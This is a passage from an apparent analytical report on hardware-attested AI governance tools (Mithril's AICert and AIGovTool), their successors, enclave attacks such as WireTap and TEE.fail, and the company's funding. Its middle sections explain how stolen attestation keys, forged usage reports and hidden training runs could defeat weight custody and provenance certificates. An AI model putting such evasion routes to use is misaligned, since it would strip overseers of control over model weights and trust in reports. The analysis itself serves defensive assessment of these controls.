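Suppose a school receives the fine-tuned TinyLlama with its AIBOM. The signature is valid, the software values are correct, and the hash of the weights matches. A teacher downloads the Alpaca file, hashes it and gets the value listed in the AIBOM. If Azure is trustworthy and AICert has no serious bug, she now knows that this file went into the run that produced these weights. This is much better evidence than a model card, which developers write about their own models and others have to take on trust.

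The teacher needed a copy of the data to do this. Alpaca is public, so anyone can get a copy as long as the publisher keeps that version online. AICert's first release accepted only publicly available data, which avoids the problem of checking private data. If a company fine-tuned a model on its private customer records, outsiders would have the hash of a file they had never seen. An auditor could examine the file and confirm the hash, but outsiders would then be relying on the auditor.

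She also needed the weights to compute the hash. People who use a model through a website don't have its weights, so an AIBOM alone cannot support Mithril's claim that end users can verify "the model they talk to". These users would also need proof from the server that answers their requests, like the proof in BlindLlama's second version.

### "Irrefutable proof"

Mithril claimed much more than this, promising "irrefutable proof" of a model's provenance in the README, on the front page and on the product page. Aguirre and Millet write that modern hardware makes this possible through cryptography, without a trusted third party.

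The company's own technical overview contradicts them. It names the cloud provider as a party to the system and says the provider "is trusted". As with BlindLlama, a dishonest provider could have the vTPM sign anything. The second condition is that AICert works correctly, and there is little evidence that it does. Aguirre and Millet concede that no third party had audited it and nobody had tested its robustness. The front page says not to use it in production.

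Such a certificate could still settle many disputes. If a customer accuses a small company of training on the wrong data, neither side has much reason to suspect Microsoft of forging the record. Once somebody has audited AICert, its certificates would be strong, though not "irrefutable", evidence for anyone who trusts Azure and has read the code.

### No copyrighted data, no backdoors

According to the product page, developers can use AICert to prove that they trained a model without copyrighted or biased data. The README extends this claim to personal data that people had not agreed to share.

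The Alpaca example shows why a hash cannot do this. Stanford researchers produced the original collection with the help of an OpenAI model and released it for non-commercial use only. A hash identifies the file, but whether a company may train a commercial product on it is a legal question, and whether the data is biased is a matter of judgement. The AIBOM also lists TinyLlama's weights as an input but not the three trillion tokens behind them, which came largely from the web and are bound to include copyrighted work. Even if the 2,000 fine-tuning examples contained no copyrighted work, the finished model would still build on weights trained on it.

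AICert can help with a weaker claim. The AI Act, as Guo and colleagues quote it, requires providers of general-purpose models to describe where their data came from, how much there was and how they filtered it. A hash contains none of this information, but if a developer writes such a description and an expert checks it against the file, the certificate can tie that file to the model.

The claim about backdoors fails in the same way, and Aguirre and Millet contradict themselves within one article. They first write that a verifier can attest that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but under future work they write that the project has yet to address detecting poisoned models and datasets. In its list of limitations, the README leaves it to users and the AI community to inspect the code and data for such threats.

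Elsewhere the README claims only that an AIBOM makes poisoning harder, which is fair. An attacker who edits the weights after training loses the certificate, so the poison has to go into a listed input, where somebody may find it.

### Certifying one run and hiding another

AICert certifies only the runs that take place on its server, so a developer can easily certify one run and keep another secret. A company could fine-tune a harmless model with AICert and then train a dangerous one in its own data centre, and the certificate for the harmless model would still be accurate.

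Hidden runs can also make the compute used to develop a certified model look smaller than it was. Suppose the developer of the TinyLlama model tries 50 different settings and publishes the best result. The AIBOM reports 2 × 10^15 operations, but all 50 runs together took 10^17. Aguirre and Millet had warned about this kind of under-reporting. If the signature covers the compute figure, AICert prevents the developer from falsifying it for one run, but not from omitting the other 49.

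The most useful way for a developer to cheat is to hide forbidden training data behind the base model. He could secretly train a model on pirated books, or on the answers to a safety test, upload it to Hugging Face as an ordinary base model, and then fine-tune it briefly on clean data with AICert. The AIBOM would be genuine and every hash in it would match, but the forbidden material would still be in the weights. A careful buyer would notice an unfamiliar base model and ask how it was made. Closing this gap would require a certificate for the base model and for every model it was built from, back to the random initial weights. AICert cannot supply the full chain because it doesn't cover training from scratch.

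Mithril suggests on its product page that developers could store certificates on a public ledger. This would stop a developer from later withdrawing a certificate unnoticed, but the ledger would contain only the certificates that developers chose to submit. A government could forbid the sale of models without a complete chain, which would cover models on the open market. To find a model that its developer keeps in-house, the government would need some account of how every large group of AI chips had been used, which AICert was not built to provide.

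### Where later systems put the trust

Several research groups have since built systems with similar aims. They differ mainly in the root of trust.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs no special hardware. A neutral organisation runs the training platform and signs the AIBOM with its own key. Developers can upload data, a model and settings, but they can't run their own code on the platform, because that would let them falsify the record. Making the AIBOM took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The platform supports only a few kinds of model built with Google's TensorFlow software, so it is far from handling a modern language model.

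The AIBoMGen paper credits AICert with strong protection of the platform but criticises it for giving little insight into training as it runs and for using its own file format. AIBoMGen uses CycloneDX, an existing standard for bills of materials that other software can read. But whoever holds its signing key can sign a false AI bill of materials, and there would be no hardware evidence to expose it. The paper suggests that a government consumer protection agency could back the service. That may suit a national regulator better than trusting Microsoft, but a foreign government would have no more reason to believe the agency than the developer. As with AICert, a developer can also avoid the platform by training elsewhere.

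*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to certify how a model performs, regardless of how it was trained. The developer sends encrypted weights to an enclave, and an auditor sends encrypted test questions. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the score to hashes of the model and the test, which is then added to a public log. When people later use the model, a second enclave proves that it is the one that was tested. Neither party sees the other's data, so the developer will find it harder to train a model to pass the test. Mithril listed a related feature, tying a model's weights to its benchmark results, among those still to come.

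The prototype used AWS Nitro Enclaves, so its users have to trust Amazon. It ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model at fewer than two tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues say the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but their table lists $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, which is about 48 times as much. The lower ratio fits an ordinary CPU without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect a GPU with confidential computing to reduce the extra cost considerably.

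They also suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that readers who distrust one manufacturer can choose which signature to believe. This makes a leak more likely, because every additional machine receives the weights and the questions, and a flaw in any one machine could expose both.

The closest successor to AICert is the work of Duddu and colleagues on attesting properties of models. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) names two roots of trust. The chip's manufacturer vouches for calculations, such as which dataset went into a training run, and an outside certifier vouches for facts that can't be computed, such as where the data came from. This distinction would have kept Mithril from making its claim about copyright. A collecting society or data supplier could sign the hash of a dataset it had licensed, and AICert could show that a model was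 fine-tuned on that dataset. A buyer who trusted both signatures would have good reason to think that this stage of the training was lawful.

In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to large language models, using Intel TDX and an Nvidia H100 GPU. They fine-tuned models with about four and eight billion parameters on a larger version of the Alpaca data. The proof covers the GPU, which AICert's registers don't identify. The hardware also protects the training from the cloud operator, so users have to trust Intel and Nvidia but not, in principle, Azure. The design doesn't cover physical tampering with the machine.

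That change creates a problem with large datasets. AICert hashes the data once before training, which is safe if the disk's operator is trusted. A hostile operator could swap the file after the server has hashed it, so *PAL\*M* hashes each record when the program reads it. Training programs read records in random order, so an ordinary running hash would give a different result each time. *PAL\*M* instead uses a multiset hash, which turns each record into a number, multiplies the numbers together, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime. If three records hash to 3, 5 and 7 and the prime is 11, the product is 105 and the remainder is 6, whatever the order. The system joins each record to its position number before hashing so that an attacker cannot swap two records unnoticed.

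Chantasantitam and colleagues report that the proofs add less than 11% to the time of common operations. Hashing record by record can add proportionally much more time when the task requires little computation. Calculating simple statistics on a large collection of books took 577 minutes with the proof and 332 without. They also describe how to link proofs, so that one for fine-tuning and one for a model's answer would together show a user which model produced the answer and how it was fine-tuned. This would provide the missing connection between an AIBOM and the model a website runs.

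*VerifiableFL* addresses the risk of an attacker stealing a signing key from an enclave. It runs each training step in an "exclave", an environment that protects a computation from interference but holds no secrets, so an attacker who reads its memory finds nothing that would help forge a proof. The signing key stays in separate hardware that software cannot read. Each step produces a signed record of its data, code and result, and an auditor can follow these records from the first data to the final model. This added less than 10% to the training time for several demanding models. The design protects the records from forgery but does not keep the training data secret, which is a reasonable trade for an AIBOM.

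*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes another way to use GPUs that cannot take part in an enclave, in this case for training with differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its data. An enclave on the CPU keeps the model, sends the heavy calculations to an untrusted GPU, and rechecks a random sample of them. Rechecking 300 random steps would catch a GPU that falsified one step in a hundred with a probability of about 95%, but would usually miss one that falsified only one step in a million.

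| System | What it certifies | Whom users have to trust | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AICert | The inputs and outputs of one fine-tuning run | Azure, and Mithril's code | Mithril Security |
| AIBoMGen | The inputs, settings and outputs of one training job | The organisation that runs the platform | Vandendriessche and colleagues |
| Attestable Audits | A model's score on a test | Amazon, in the prototype | Schnabl and colleagues |
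| Laminator | Training, test results and single answers | Intel, plus certifiers for facts about the data | Duddu and colleagues |
| PAL\*M | The same for large language models, including fine-tuning | Intel and Nvidia, plus a source of reference values | Chantasantitam and colleagues |
| VerifiableFL | Every step of a joint training run | The makers of the hardware that signs the records | Guo and colleagues |

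Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the hardware maker from the list. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a scheme called ZkAudit that would also help with secret datasets. The developer publishes a proof that ties the model to a dataset without revealing either. An auditor can later ask a question about the data, such as whether it contains a certain book, and receive an answer with a proof that it is correct. However, these proofs take a lot of computation. Duddu and colleagues cite a proof for logistic regression, one of the simplest machine learning methods, on about 262,000 records with 1,024 attributes each. A single pass through the data took 72 seconds. Such a model has roughly a thousand weights, about a millionth as many as TinyLlama.

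## Attacks on enclaves and what they mean for the two demonstrations

AIGovTool, AICert and most of their successors depend on signing keys that are supposed to be impossible to extract. Since 2024, researchers have extracted such keys from several kinds of processor. These attacks matter more for AIGovTool than for AICert because in AIGovTool, the untrusted party owns the machine.

### The SGX fuse keys

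On 26 August 2024, Mark Ermolov of the Russian security company Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted two root keys from an Intel processor. Every SGX processor has its own pair, which Intel burns into fuses on the chip during manufacture. One key supports remote attestation, and the other supports sealing, which lets an enclave store encrypted data for later use. CyberMaterial reported that Ermolov saw this as a threat to the whole of SGX.

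Lauverjat replied for Mithril in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* that the keys were "encrypted and unusable". Ermolov had copied them as they are stored in the fuses, encrypted with another key, the Global Wrapping Key, which he did not have. Lauverjat added that the flaw affected only discontinued processors and that nobody needed to do anything. Intel (2024) agreed and pointed out that Ermolov had physical access to an unpatched, badly configured machine. heise online, reporting independently in *Intel encryption technology SGX*, also saw little practical significance for servers, since the chip was a cheap Celeron that Intel had stopped making years earlier.

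Lauverjat explained how his conclusion could fail. Each chip has its own fuse keys, but all chips made from the same mask (the template for printing the circuits) share one wrapping key. An attacker who had both the wrapping key and a chip's encrypted fuse keys could forge attestations. Lauverjat expected reading the wrapping key out of the circuitry to be "orders of magnitude harder" than reading the fuses, and he thought a software flaw was the more realistic route.

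Nineteen months later, on 31 March 2026, Ermolov posted that he had extracted the wrapping key from a Gemini Lake processor, the same family of cheap chips. Intel (2026) still calls this a claim, but confirms that a key of this kind decrypts a device's SGX key. Intel then came close to accepting the result by revising an older advisory (Intel, 2022) to add the flaw, credit Ermolov with the research and rate the severity as medium. It plans no further fixes for these chips, but advises manufacturers to configure them properly and owners to prevent strangers from getting physical access to them.

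Mithril was therefore right in 2024 about what Ermolov had and about server processors, which neither claim applies to. Its statement that the keys "cannot be decrypted" was wrong. Lauverjat also classified the problem as a weakness rather than a vulnerability, but Intel now lists it as a vulnerability.

As a fallback, he relied on Intel to revoke the affected processors if their attestation was ever broken, after which customers' software would reject them automatically. But Intel announced no revocation. It reported only "informational changes" to its attestation service, which refer users to the advisory. Software may therefore still accept these chips unless its own rules exclude them.

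The attack matters even though the chip is old and cheap, because an attacker can choose which chip signs the report. Lauverjat acknowledges that BlindAI is affected and offers a custom client program that would refuse these processors. AIGovTool grew out of BlindAI. If its custodian's server accepts the same chips, a borrower with the keys from an old budget computer could forge a report without touching the leased server. Mithril hasn't published which processors the server accepts. Refusing Gemini Lake chips would close this particular gap.

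### Attacks on server processors

In 2025, two groups of researchers attacked data-centre processors through the connection between the processor and its memory modules. An enclave's data is encrypted when it crosses this connection, but someone with access to the motherboard can fit an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its socket, to observe or disturb the encrypted traffic.

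Intel accepted a weakness in SGX's encryption so that it could protect more memory. SGX on older PC chips used a stronger scheme, but it could protect only 512 megabytes, far too little for a language model such as Llama 2 7B. To protect up to a terabyte, Intel's server chips use deterministic encryption, in which the same value in the same memory location is always encrypted the same way. An observer cannot decrypt the memory traffic directly but can recognise repeats, and may be able to work out a secret key if the pattern of repeats depends on it.

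Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue used this weakness in an attack named WireTap to extract the key with which an SGX machine signs its attestations, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham took a different approach in Battering RAM, using a device that interferes with the signals to give the attacker access to memory that should be off limits. SecurityWeek notes that the same team's earlier attack, BadRAM, had broken AMD's protections with $10 worth of equipment. Intel and AMD fixed BadRAM in software, but the researchers say Battering RAM has no easy fix because the weakness is in the hardware.

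Both new attacks worked on servers with an older type of memory, DDR4. Within weeks, the WireTap group extended its method to the current type, DDR5. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report extracting an attestation key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. With that key they could sign reports for programs that ran without protection. They also presented an Nvidia GPU's attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran AI software unprotected while it passed Nvidia's check. They built their equipment for observing memory traffic from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

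Some of the attacks disclosed in 2026 need no physical access. In April, ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that a dishonest cloud provider could carry out in software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, AMD leaves part of the chip's memory routing for the motherboard's firmware to set up, and the provider controls that firmware. Malicious firmware could leave the routing open to change, then read or alter protected virtual machines and forge their attestation reports. The attack succeeded every time. In August, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-20898* (2026) listed a flaw in the Xeon firmware that checks for memory aliases, which are two addresses that lead to the same memory. Battering RAM creates this kind of alias. The flaw has a severity score of 8.5 out of 10, although an attacker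 would already need high privileges on the machine.

| Attack | Processors | Access and cost | What the researchers obtained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuse keys (2024) and wrapping key (2026) | Intel Gemini Lake | Physical access; no published cost | By Ermolov's account, a chip's root keys and the key that decrypts them | Intel |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel third-generation Xeon | Physical access; under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key | SecurityWeek |
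| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel third-generation Xeon; AMD servers with SEV-SNP | Brief physical access; under €50 | Access to protected memory | KU Leuven |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel fifth-generation Xeon; AMD Zen 5 | Physical access and control of the operating system; under $1,000 | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX; signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine | Chuang and colleagues |
| Fabricked (2026) | AMD Zen 5, with firmware updates also for Zen 3 and 4 | Control of the host's firmware; no physical access | Access to protected memory; forged attestation reports | Tom's Hardware |

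*TEE.fail* (2025) extends the DDR5 research to Intel's fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. Together, the attacks cover nearly every server processor that can now run an enclave.

### The attacker whom the chipmakers leave out

Intel and AMD do not dispute the physical attacks, but say they never promised that their products would stop them. Intel writes that its memory encryption gives only limited secrecy against an attacker with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. It says it published these limits in 2021, and it declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise announces no fix, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

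This position is defensible for servers in a guarded data centre. Schneier (2025) objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to resist. The more specific problem, according to Chuang and colleagues, is that the chipmakers design for data centres whose operator keeps intruders out, but many customers buy the technology so that they won't have to trust the operator.

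AIGovTool is a clear case of this mismatch, because the borrower could work on the server undisturbed for months. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel, which a thief in someone else's data centre would struggle to get but a borrower who administers the machine already has. KU Leuven lists maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible ways for an attacker to gain access, and in FLI's scenario the borrower is a government. Mithril's demonstration used a third-generation Xeon, the generation that WireTap and Battering RAM broke.

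Later research confirms FLI's 2023 warning about hardware attacks, but the warning reads like an item on a list of improvements. The vulnerability is a flaw in the choice of hardware, because AIGovTool is meant to restrain the same party that Intel excludes from its threat model.

### AIGovTool after the theft of an attestation key

Suppose the hospital that leases an X-ray model has an extracted key that Intel's system still accepts. The hospital writes an ordinary program and uses the key to sign a report stating that this program is Mithril's enclave. The company's server finds a valid signature and the right hash, so it sends the model. The encrypted connection ends in the hospital's program, which saves the weights to disk. The first guarantee, that the borrower has no direct access to the weights, fails as soon as the model is delivered.

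The usage reports fail next, and this failure is harder to notice. The fake program can request a few more queries every week, as an honest customer would, while a copy of the model analyzes thousands of X-rays on another machine. These false reports may do more harm than no reports, because the company has a reason to believe them.

The off-switch still works on the program that checks for permission, but not on the copy, which runs without that check. The company also cannot recover the weights by refusing the key from then on.

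The hospital could also use a key stolen from any other processor that the company's server accepts, including one that somebody else bought second-hand and attacked in another country. Many dishonest borrowers could use the same stolen key until someone noticed and blocked it.

A borrower could also attack the enclave's memory instead of the attestation key. The method used in WireTap and TEE.fail, recognizing repeats, works best on data with few possible values, so it is better suited to stealing a short key than to copying gigabytes of weights. Battering RAM gives more direct access. Chuang and colleagues also took a secret key directly from one blockchain service's enclave without attacking the machine's attestation, so it would not be enough to protect only attestation keys better.

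These failures hurt the custodian far more than the borrower, because reading the hospital's X-rays this way requires access to the hospital's machine, which the custodian does not have.

How much these attacks matter depends on who the borrower is. A hospital has little to gain from stealing an X-ray classifier and could face a lawsuit, so the enclave may be adequate protection. A state that wants one of the world's most capable models could easily afford $1,000 worth of equipment, and the custodian might have no court in which to sue it.

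### Why AICert is exposed differently

AICert does not use SGX. Its quotes come from a vTPM that Azure runs, so a key from an SGX processor cannot sign them. The developer rents the machine over the internet, and the buyer who later checks the AIBOM has no contact with the machine, so neither can attach anything to its motherboard.

Azure can carry out these attacks, but it doesn't need to, because it could already have the vTPM sign a false quote. AICert's users had to trust Azure before the 2025 attacks, and they still do. Lauverjat correctly notes that the fuse-key flaw does not affect Mithril's TPM-based projects, but this doesn't make a vTPM the stronger technology, because a bribed technician would have no memory encryption to defeat.

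A thief who breaks AIGovTool gets the model weights, whereas one who steals the key behind AICert's quotes could issue false AI bills of materials, for instance to present a model trained on pirated books as the product of clean data. Azure could withdraw the key, but honest certificates signed with it would also come under suspicion, since a forger can backdate a certificate. The public ledger that Mithril suggested would help here, because the thief could not have made any certificate recorded in it before the theft.

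Mithril could remove Azure from the list of trusted parties by moving AICert to a confidential virtual machine, which encrypts the memory. Lauverjat writes that some of the company's projects already use AMD's version. AICert would then have to withstand attacks by the provider, which controls the firmware, the hypervisor and the building. Fabricked would have let a dishonest provider forge the attestation on which such a certificate depends. AMD has issued firmware updates, which a verifier should require. Updates cannot stop TEE.fail, so the certificate would still depend on the provider's staff not tampering with the hardware. The change would still be worth making, because tampering would require tools and physical access to the server, whereas it now requires only a privileged account.

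### Enclosures, location checks, revocation and new chips

A tamper-evident enclosure is a sealed case that shows when somebody has opened it. More elaborate versions have sensors that trigger erasure of the keys. Installing an interposer between the memory and the motherboard requires opening the case, so an enclosure could reveal or prevent that step of the attack. But a seal helps only if the custodian can send someone to inspect it, and a borrower with a key from another, unsealed machine doesn't have to open the case. An enclosure would therefore also need a rule that only the sealed machine's processor may receive the model. Chuang and colleagues do not include enclosures among their remedies, and neither they nor the KU Leuven researchers report an attack on a server that had one.

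Chuang and colleagues discuss how a service can keep a list of individual processors in places known to be secure and refuse all others. A looser version checks that the machine belongs to a reputable cloud. Intel partly supports this by letting platform owners show during attestation which machines they control. Several blockchain services were introducing such checks after TEE.fail, but Chuang and colleagues report no test of how well they work.

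For AIGovTool, a list of approved processors would prevent the use of keys taken from other machines, but the borrower could still attack the approved machine on its own premises. Moving that machine to a guarded site would prevent this, but it would also defeat the purpose of the lease, which was to let the borrower run the model on its own infrastructure. Two allies might accept a data centre run by a neutral party as a compromise.

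Checks of this kind also need a connection that ends at the approved machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which both of Mithril's prototypes rely on. Sardar's group tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented an attack in which a client verifies a genuine server but encrypts its data to a compromised one. The affected products include Meta's private processing for WhatsApp. SC Media does not mention Mithril's software, so it is unclear whether AIGovTool or AICert has the flaw.

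Lauverjat relied on revocation, which requires somebody to know that a key has leaked. KU Leuven says that Battering RAM leaves no trace, and the machine that Chuang and colleagues broke still counted as fully trusted. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* examined six SGX flaws and found that manufacturers took almost two months on average to release updates after public disclosure, which left developers to choose between refusing many customers and accepting vulnerable machines. Intel's *Software Security Guidance* describes how signed updates can restore trust in a processor, but Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that no update can change the memory encryption in current chips.

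A newer product with the same aim as AIGovTool has the same difficulty. In September 2026, the company OPAQUE released Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that keeps a model's weights encrypted until the customer's hardware proves it meets the owner's conditions. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), the software checks for revoked keys before it releases the weights, but a valid signature cannot show whether an attacker has already taken the key out of the hardware. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on real Intel, AMD and Nvidia hardware. Its 91 public tests use made-up evidence and check only the program's logic, so passing them does not show that the system can resist a physical attack.

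New chips are the most thorough remedy, but improvements so far are partial. Intel says an integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But TEE.fail, which only observes memory traffic, succeeded on fifth-generation Xeon. Chuang and colleagues want encryption that never repeats itself and still covers a large memory, and they write that this needs more research.

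AIGovTool would have to change hardware in any case. In October 2026, Intel announced that its upcoming Diamond Rapids processors will be the last Xeons with SGX (Tom's Hardware, *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*). Intel did not give security as a reason, and it will support existing machines into the early 2030s. It is directing customers to TDX, which can protect existing software without extensive changes. TDX relies on the same Intel signing enclave as SGX, and the key that Chuang and colleagues extracted from that enclave let them forge reports for both.

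## Funding, the turn to web agents and the unfinished roadmap

Moving AIGovTool off SGX would have taken engineers and money. Mithril shifted its resources to LaVague, a framework for building web agents, in the spring of 2024, but that summer it promised to make AIGovTool work with GPUs by the end of the year. Within months, a much richer Paris company had bought Mithril, according to two unnamed sources cited by Sifted, a news site that covers European startups.

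### The pre-seed round

In May 2023, Mithril announced a €1.2 million pre-seed funding round. According to Help Net Security, three funds led the round: CyberImpact, a French cybersecurity fund; Polytechnique Ventures, a French fund for research-heavy companies; and ITFarm, a Japanese fund based in Silicon Valley that had invested in Zoom. UC Berkeley's startup incubator also invested.

*Mithril Security raises €1.2M in a pre-seed round* (2023), an entry dated 26 May in Nordic 9's investment database, converts the sum to $1.31 million. It lists Auriga Partners as an investor, while Help Net Security lists CyberImpact instead. The other three investors match, so the two names may refer to the same investment, for instance if one is a fund and the other is the firm that manages it.

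The Berkeley incubator invested when Mithril joined its programme, in early 2022 or earlier. Some of the €1.2 million therefore seems to have arrived long before the announcement, which may be why Huynh dates the round to 2022.

The investors backed BlindBox, a commercial privacy tool. The announcement presents it as a way for hospitals, banks and law firms to use large language models on data they could not safely send to ChatGPT, and does not mention AI governance. Mithril created the public repositories for AICert and AIGovTool less than ten weeks later, in July 2023.

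The €1.2 million came to about €67,000 for each of the 18 people who worked at Mithril in early 2022, perhaps enough to employ an engineer in France for a year. Millet said in the announcement that Mithril was preparing a second funding round for the end of 2023. The company wanted to expand in North America and Europe and to do for data in outside systems what HTTPS, the standard for encrypted web connections, had done for websites.

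It is unclear whether that second round took place. Neither Huynh's account of the company's history from early 2024 nor Sifted's report on the sale mentions one. That is weak evidence that it did not, since startups do not announce every investment.

### The OpenAI grant

OpenAI started its Cybersecurity Grant Program in June 2023 with a budget of $1 million. It planned to award this in increments of $10,000, as money or credits for its AI services, according to SC Media's *New $1M cybersecurity grant unveiled by OpenAI*. OpenAI's suggested projects included confidential computing on GPUs, which Mithril was already trying to approximate with BlindLlama.

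Huynh's *Mithril Security is supported by OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant to build Confidential AI* lists what Mithril would produce with the grant. At the time, BlindLlama could run only software packaged in Docker, a common container format. Mithril would extend it to Kubernetes, which runs many containers together, so that it could protect more complex services. Mithril also promised a minimal operating system for Azure that a TPM could measure from start-up, a Python client and documentation, all under an open-source licence.

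Mithril delivered most or all of this. OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) includes the company's work among eight highlighted projects and links to its code and whitepaper. OpenAI calls the result a proof of concept, meant to show that people can send data to an AI provider without exposing it even to administrators. OpenAI does not report any test of whether Mithril achieved this.

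Part of the grant probably benefited FLI too. AICert fine-tunes its models on Mithril OS, the operating system that Mithril developed with OpenAI's support.

Neither OpenAI nor Huynh gives the size of the grant. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reports that the company had reviewed more than a thousand applications and funded 28 projects. If it had divided the original $1 million equally, each project would have received about $36,000. This is only a rough guide, because the budget may have grown and the awards may have differed widely, but it suggests that the grant was much smaller than Mithril's pre-seed round. OpenAI's endorsement was also valuable to a small company whose business depended on trust, and Mithril put it at the top of its website.

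### What FLI contributed

The size of FLI's contribution is also unknown. Mithril Security's website lists Anthony Aguirre's praise under the heading "What our clients say", which suggests that FLI paid for at least some of the work. Huynh and Millet call FLI a partner.

FLI's public lists of grants do not establish whether it funded Mithril. FLI's *2024 Grants* lists six awards and its *2025 Grants* lists eight, none of them to Mithril. Both pages include only some of the year's grants, and neither covers 2023, when Mithril built AIGovTool. If FLI hired Mithril as a contractor, the payment would not be a grant. FLI's US tax returns might not reveal it either, because an American nonprofit has to name only its five highest-paid contractors, and only if they received more than $100,000.

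Knowing the amount would help readers judge the joint article on AICert. Millet wrote it with the head of an organisation that may have been one of his company's larger sources of income, and both wanted AICert to succeed.

### From a hackathon to the main business

In early March 2024, Huynh entered a hackathon in San Francisco, hoping to win an Apple Vision Pro headset. He did not win, but the program he built there became LaVague.

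The first version of LaVague used a language model to turn plain-language instructions into code for Selenium, a widely used tool that lets programs control a web browser. A developer who has to check that an online shop's checkout still works after every update would normally write such code by hand, with a line for each click and form field. With LaVague, the developer could describe the steps in a sentence or two instead.

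Later versions could pursue a goal over several pages. What's Trending in AI gives the example of an agent that has to find and print the installation steps for a software library. The agent's world model uses the goal and the current page to determine the next step. Its action engine then turns that step into browser commands and runs them through Selenium or a similar tool.

Huynh published the code after the hackathon, and it reached first place on Hacker News, a popular discussion site for programmers. In LaVague's launch post, he writes that he and his team decided after a "(very) short exchange" to move Mithril's resources to the new project. Like any startup, he explains, the company needed a product that enough people wanted. He writes that the focus on enclaves had "not borne the fruits we hoped for", but that work with partners such as FLI would continue.

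That work continued for a while. Mithril last changed AICert's public code in June 2024, about three months after the hackathon, and FLI published the joint article in July.

LaVague drew far more public interest than AIGovTool and AICert. By mid-2026, it had 6,366 stars on GitHub and 573 forks (copies that other users make under their own accounts). In the spring of 2025, the other two together had 22 stars and two forks. Outsiders also contributed to LaVague. A January 2025 copy of RepositoryStats' *lavague-ai/LaVague* counts 715 changes to the main code and 296 accepted proposals for changes, and What's Trending in AI lists 31 contributors.

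Mithril still had to find paying customers. Huynh planned to keep the core of LaVague free and sell large companies a hosted version and extra features for security, compliance and scale. In the first three months, he also aimed to build an open dataset of web interactions and a model that would carry out 95% of a representative set of them correctly.

Mithril Security later described LaVague as "our primary business focus" on its Station F profile page. It said it was about to launch a managed platform and wanted to grow to 50 people within 12 months. The undated page lists no job openings despite these hiring plans, although the company may have advertised elsewhere.

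Millet's summer 2024 update does not mention LaVague. He reviews three years of work on enclaves, then sets out plans for AIGovTool, AICert and BlindLlama as if these were still the centre of the business. A policymaker or customer who read only that post would not have known that the company had moved its resources to another product a few months before, as Huynh had openly said in his own post.

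### The reported sale to H Company

H Company, a Paris startup that develops AI agents, acquired Mithril in the second half of 2024, according to two sources who Sifted says had direct knowledge of the matter. H had raised $220 million in May 2024, before it released any product. Huynh and part of his team joined H, but one of the sources said he has since left. Neither Huynh nor H answered Sifted's questions, and the price is unknown.

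A profile on the recruitment site Stackforce gives Sifted's report of the sale a little circumstantial support. It belongs to a security engineer who worked at Mithril until October 2024 and started at H the same month, though one person can change jobs for many reasons. The sale seems likely but is unconfirmed.

If the purchase happened, H seems to have wanted the web agents. Software companies put a lot of effort into testing their websites, which made LaVague useful to them, and one of Sifted's sources says that H paid more attention to automated web testing after the purchase. H was also preparing a testing agent, Tester H, which some customers were already trying privately. Nothing in the report suggests that H was interested in hardware-backed governance.

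H was entering a crowded market. At the end of 2024, it announced that its first agent, Runner H, had scored 67% on WebVoyager, which tests agents on real websites. A comparable Anthropic system had scored 52%. By the time of Sifted's report, OpenAI's Operator had reached 87%, Google's Project Mariner 83.5% and the British startup Proxy 82%. An unreleased version of H's agent scored 91%, according to one of the sources. In June 2025, H released three agents, including Runner H (Euronews, 2025). A small team working on LaVague alone would have had to compete with all of these companies.

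LaVague's public code last changed on 21 January 2025, and the software directory dev.co still gave that date in July 2026. The number of open issues (unclosed bug reports and requests) rose from 77 in January 2025 to 104 by July 2026. People evidently kept trying the software after its developers stopped updating the public version. LaVague's documentation was still online in June 2026.

Mithril's current status is harder to establish. Its website, still online in 2026, advertises AICert and BlindLlama and offers consultations, but does not mention H Company or LaVague. Motherbase, a commercial database of startups, marked Mithril as "up & running" in January 2025, after the reported sale, and estimated that it had 15 employees. However, Motherbase is not an official register and bases that label on signs of activity. BlindLlama's second version received code changes as late as March 2025.

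None of this shows whether Mithril still does business. A buyer can keep a company running as a subsidiary, and a website can stay online after the business closes. The founders' whereabouts are also uncertain. Sifted's source says that Huynh left H but does not say where he went, and Sifted's report does not mention Millet or Bessaa.

### The promises of summer 2024

Millet's update contains the clearest list of what Mithril planned to do next. It came out around July 2024, shortly before or during the months when H reportedly bought the company. The table compares his promises with the public record.

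| Product | Promise | Deadline | Evidence of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
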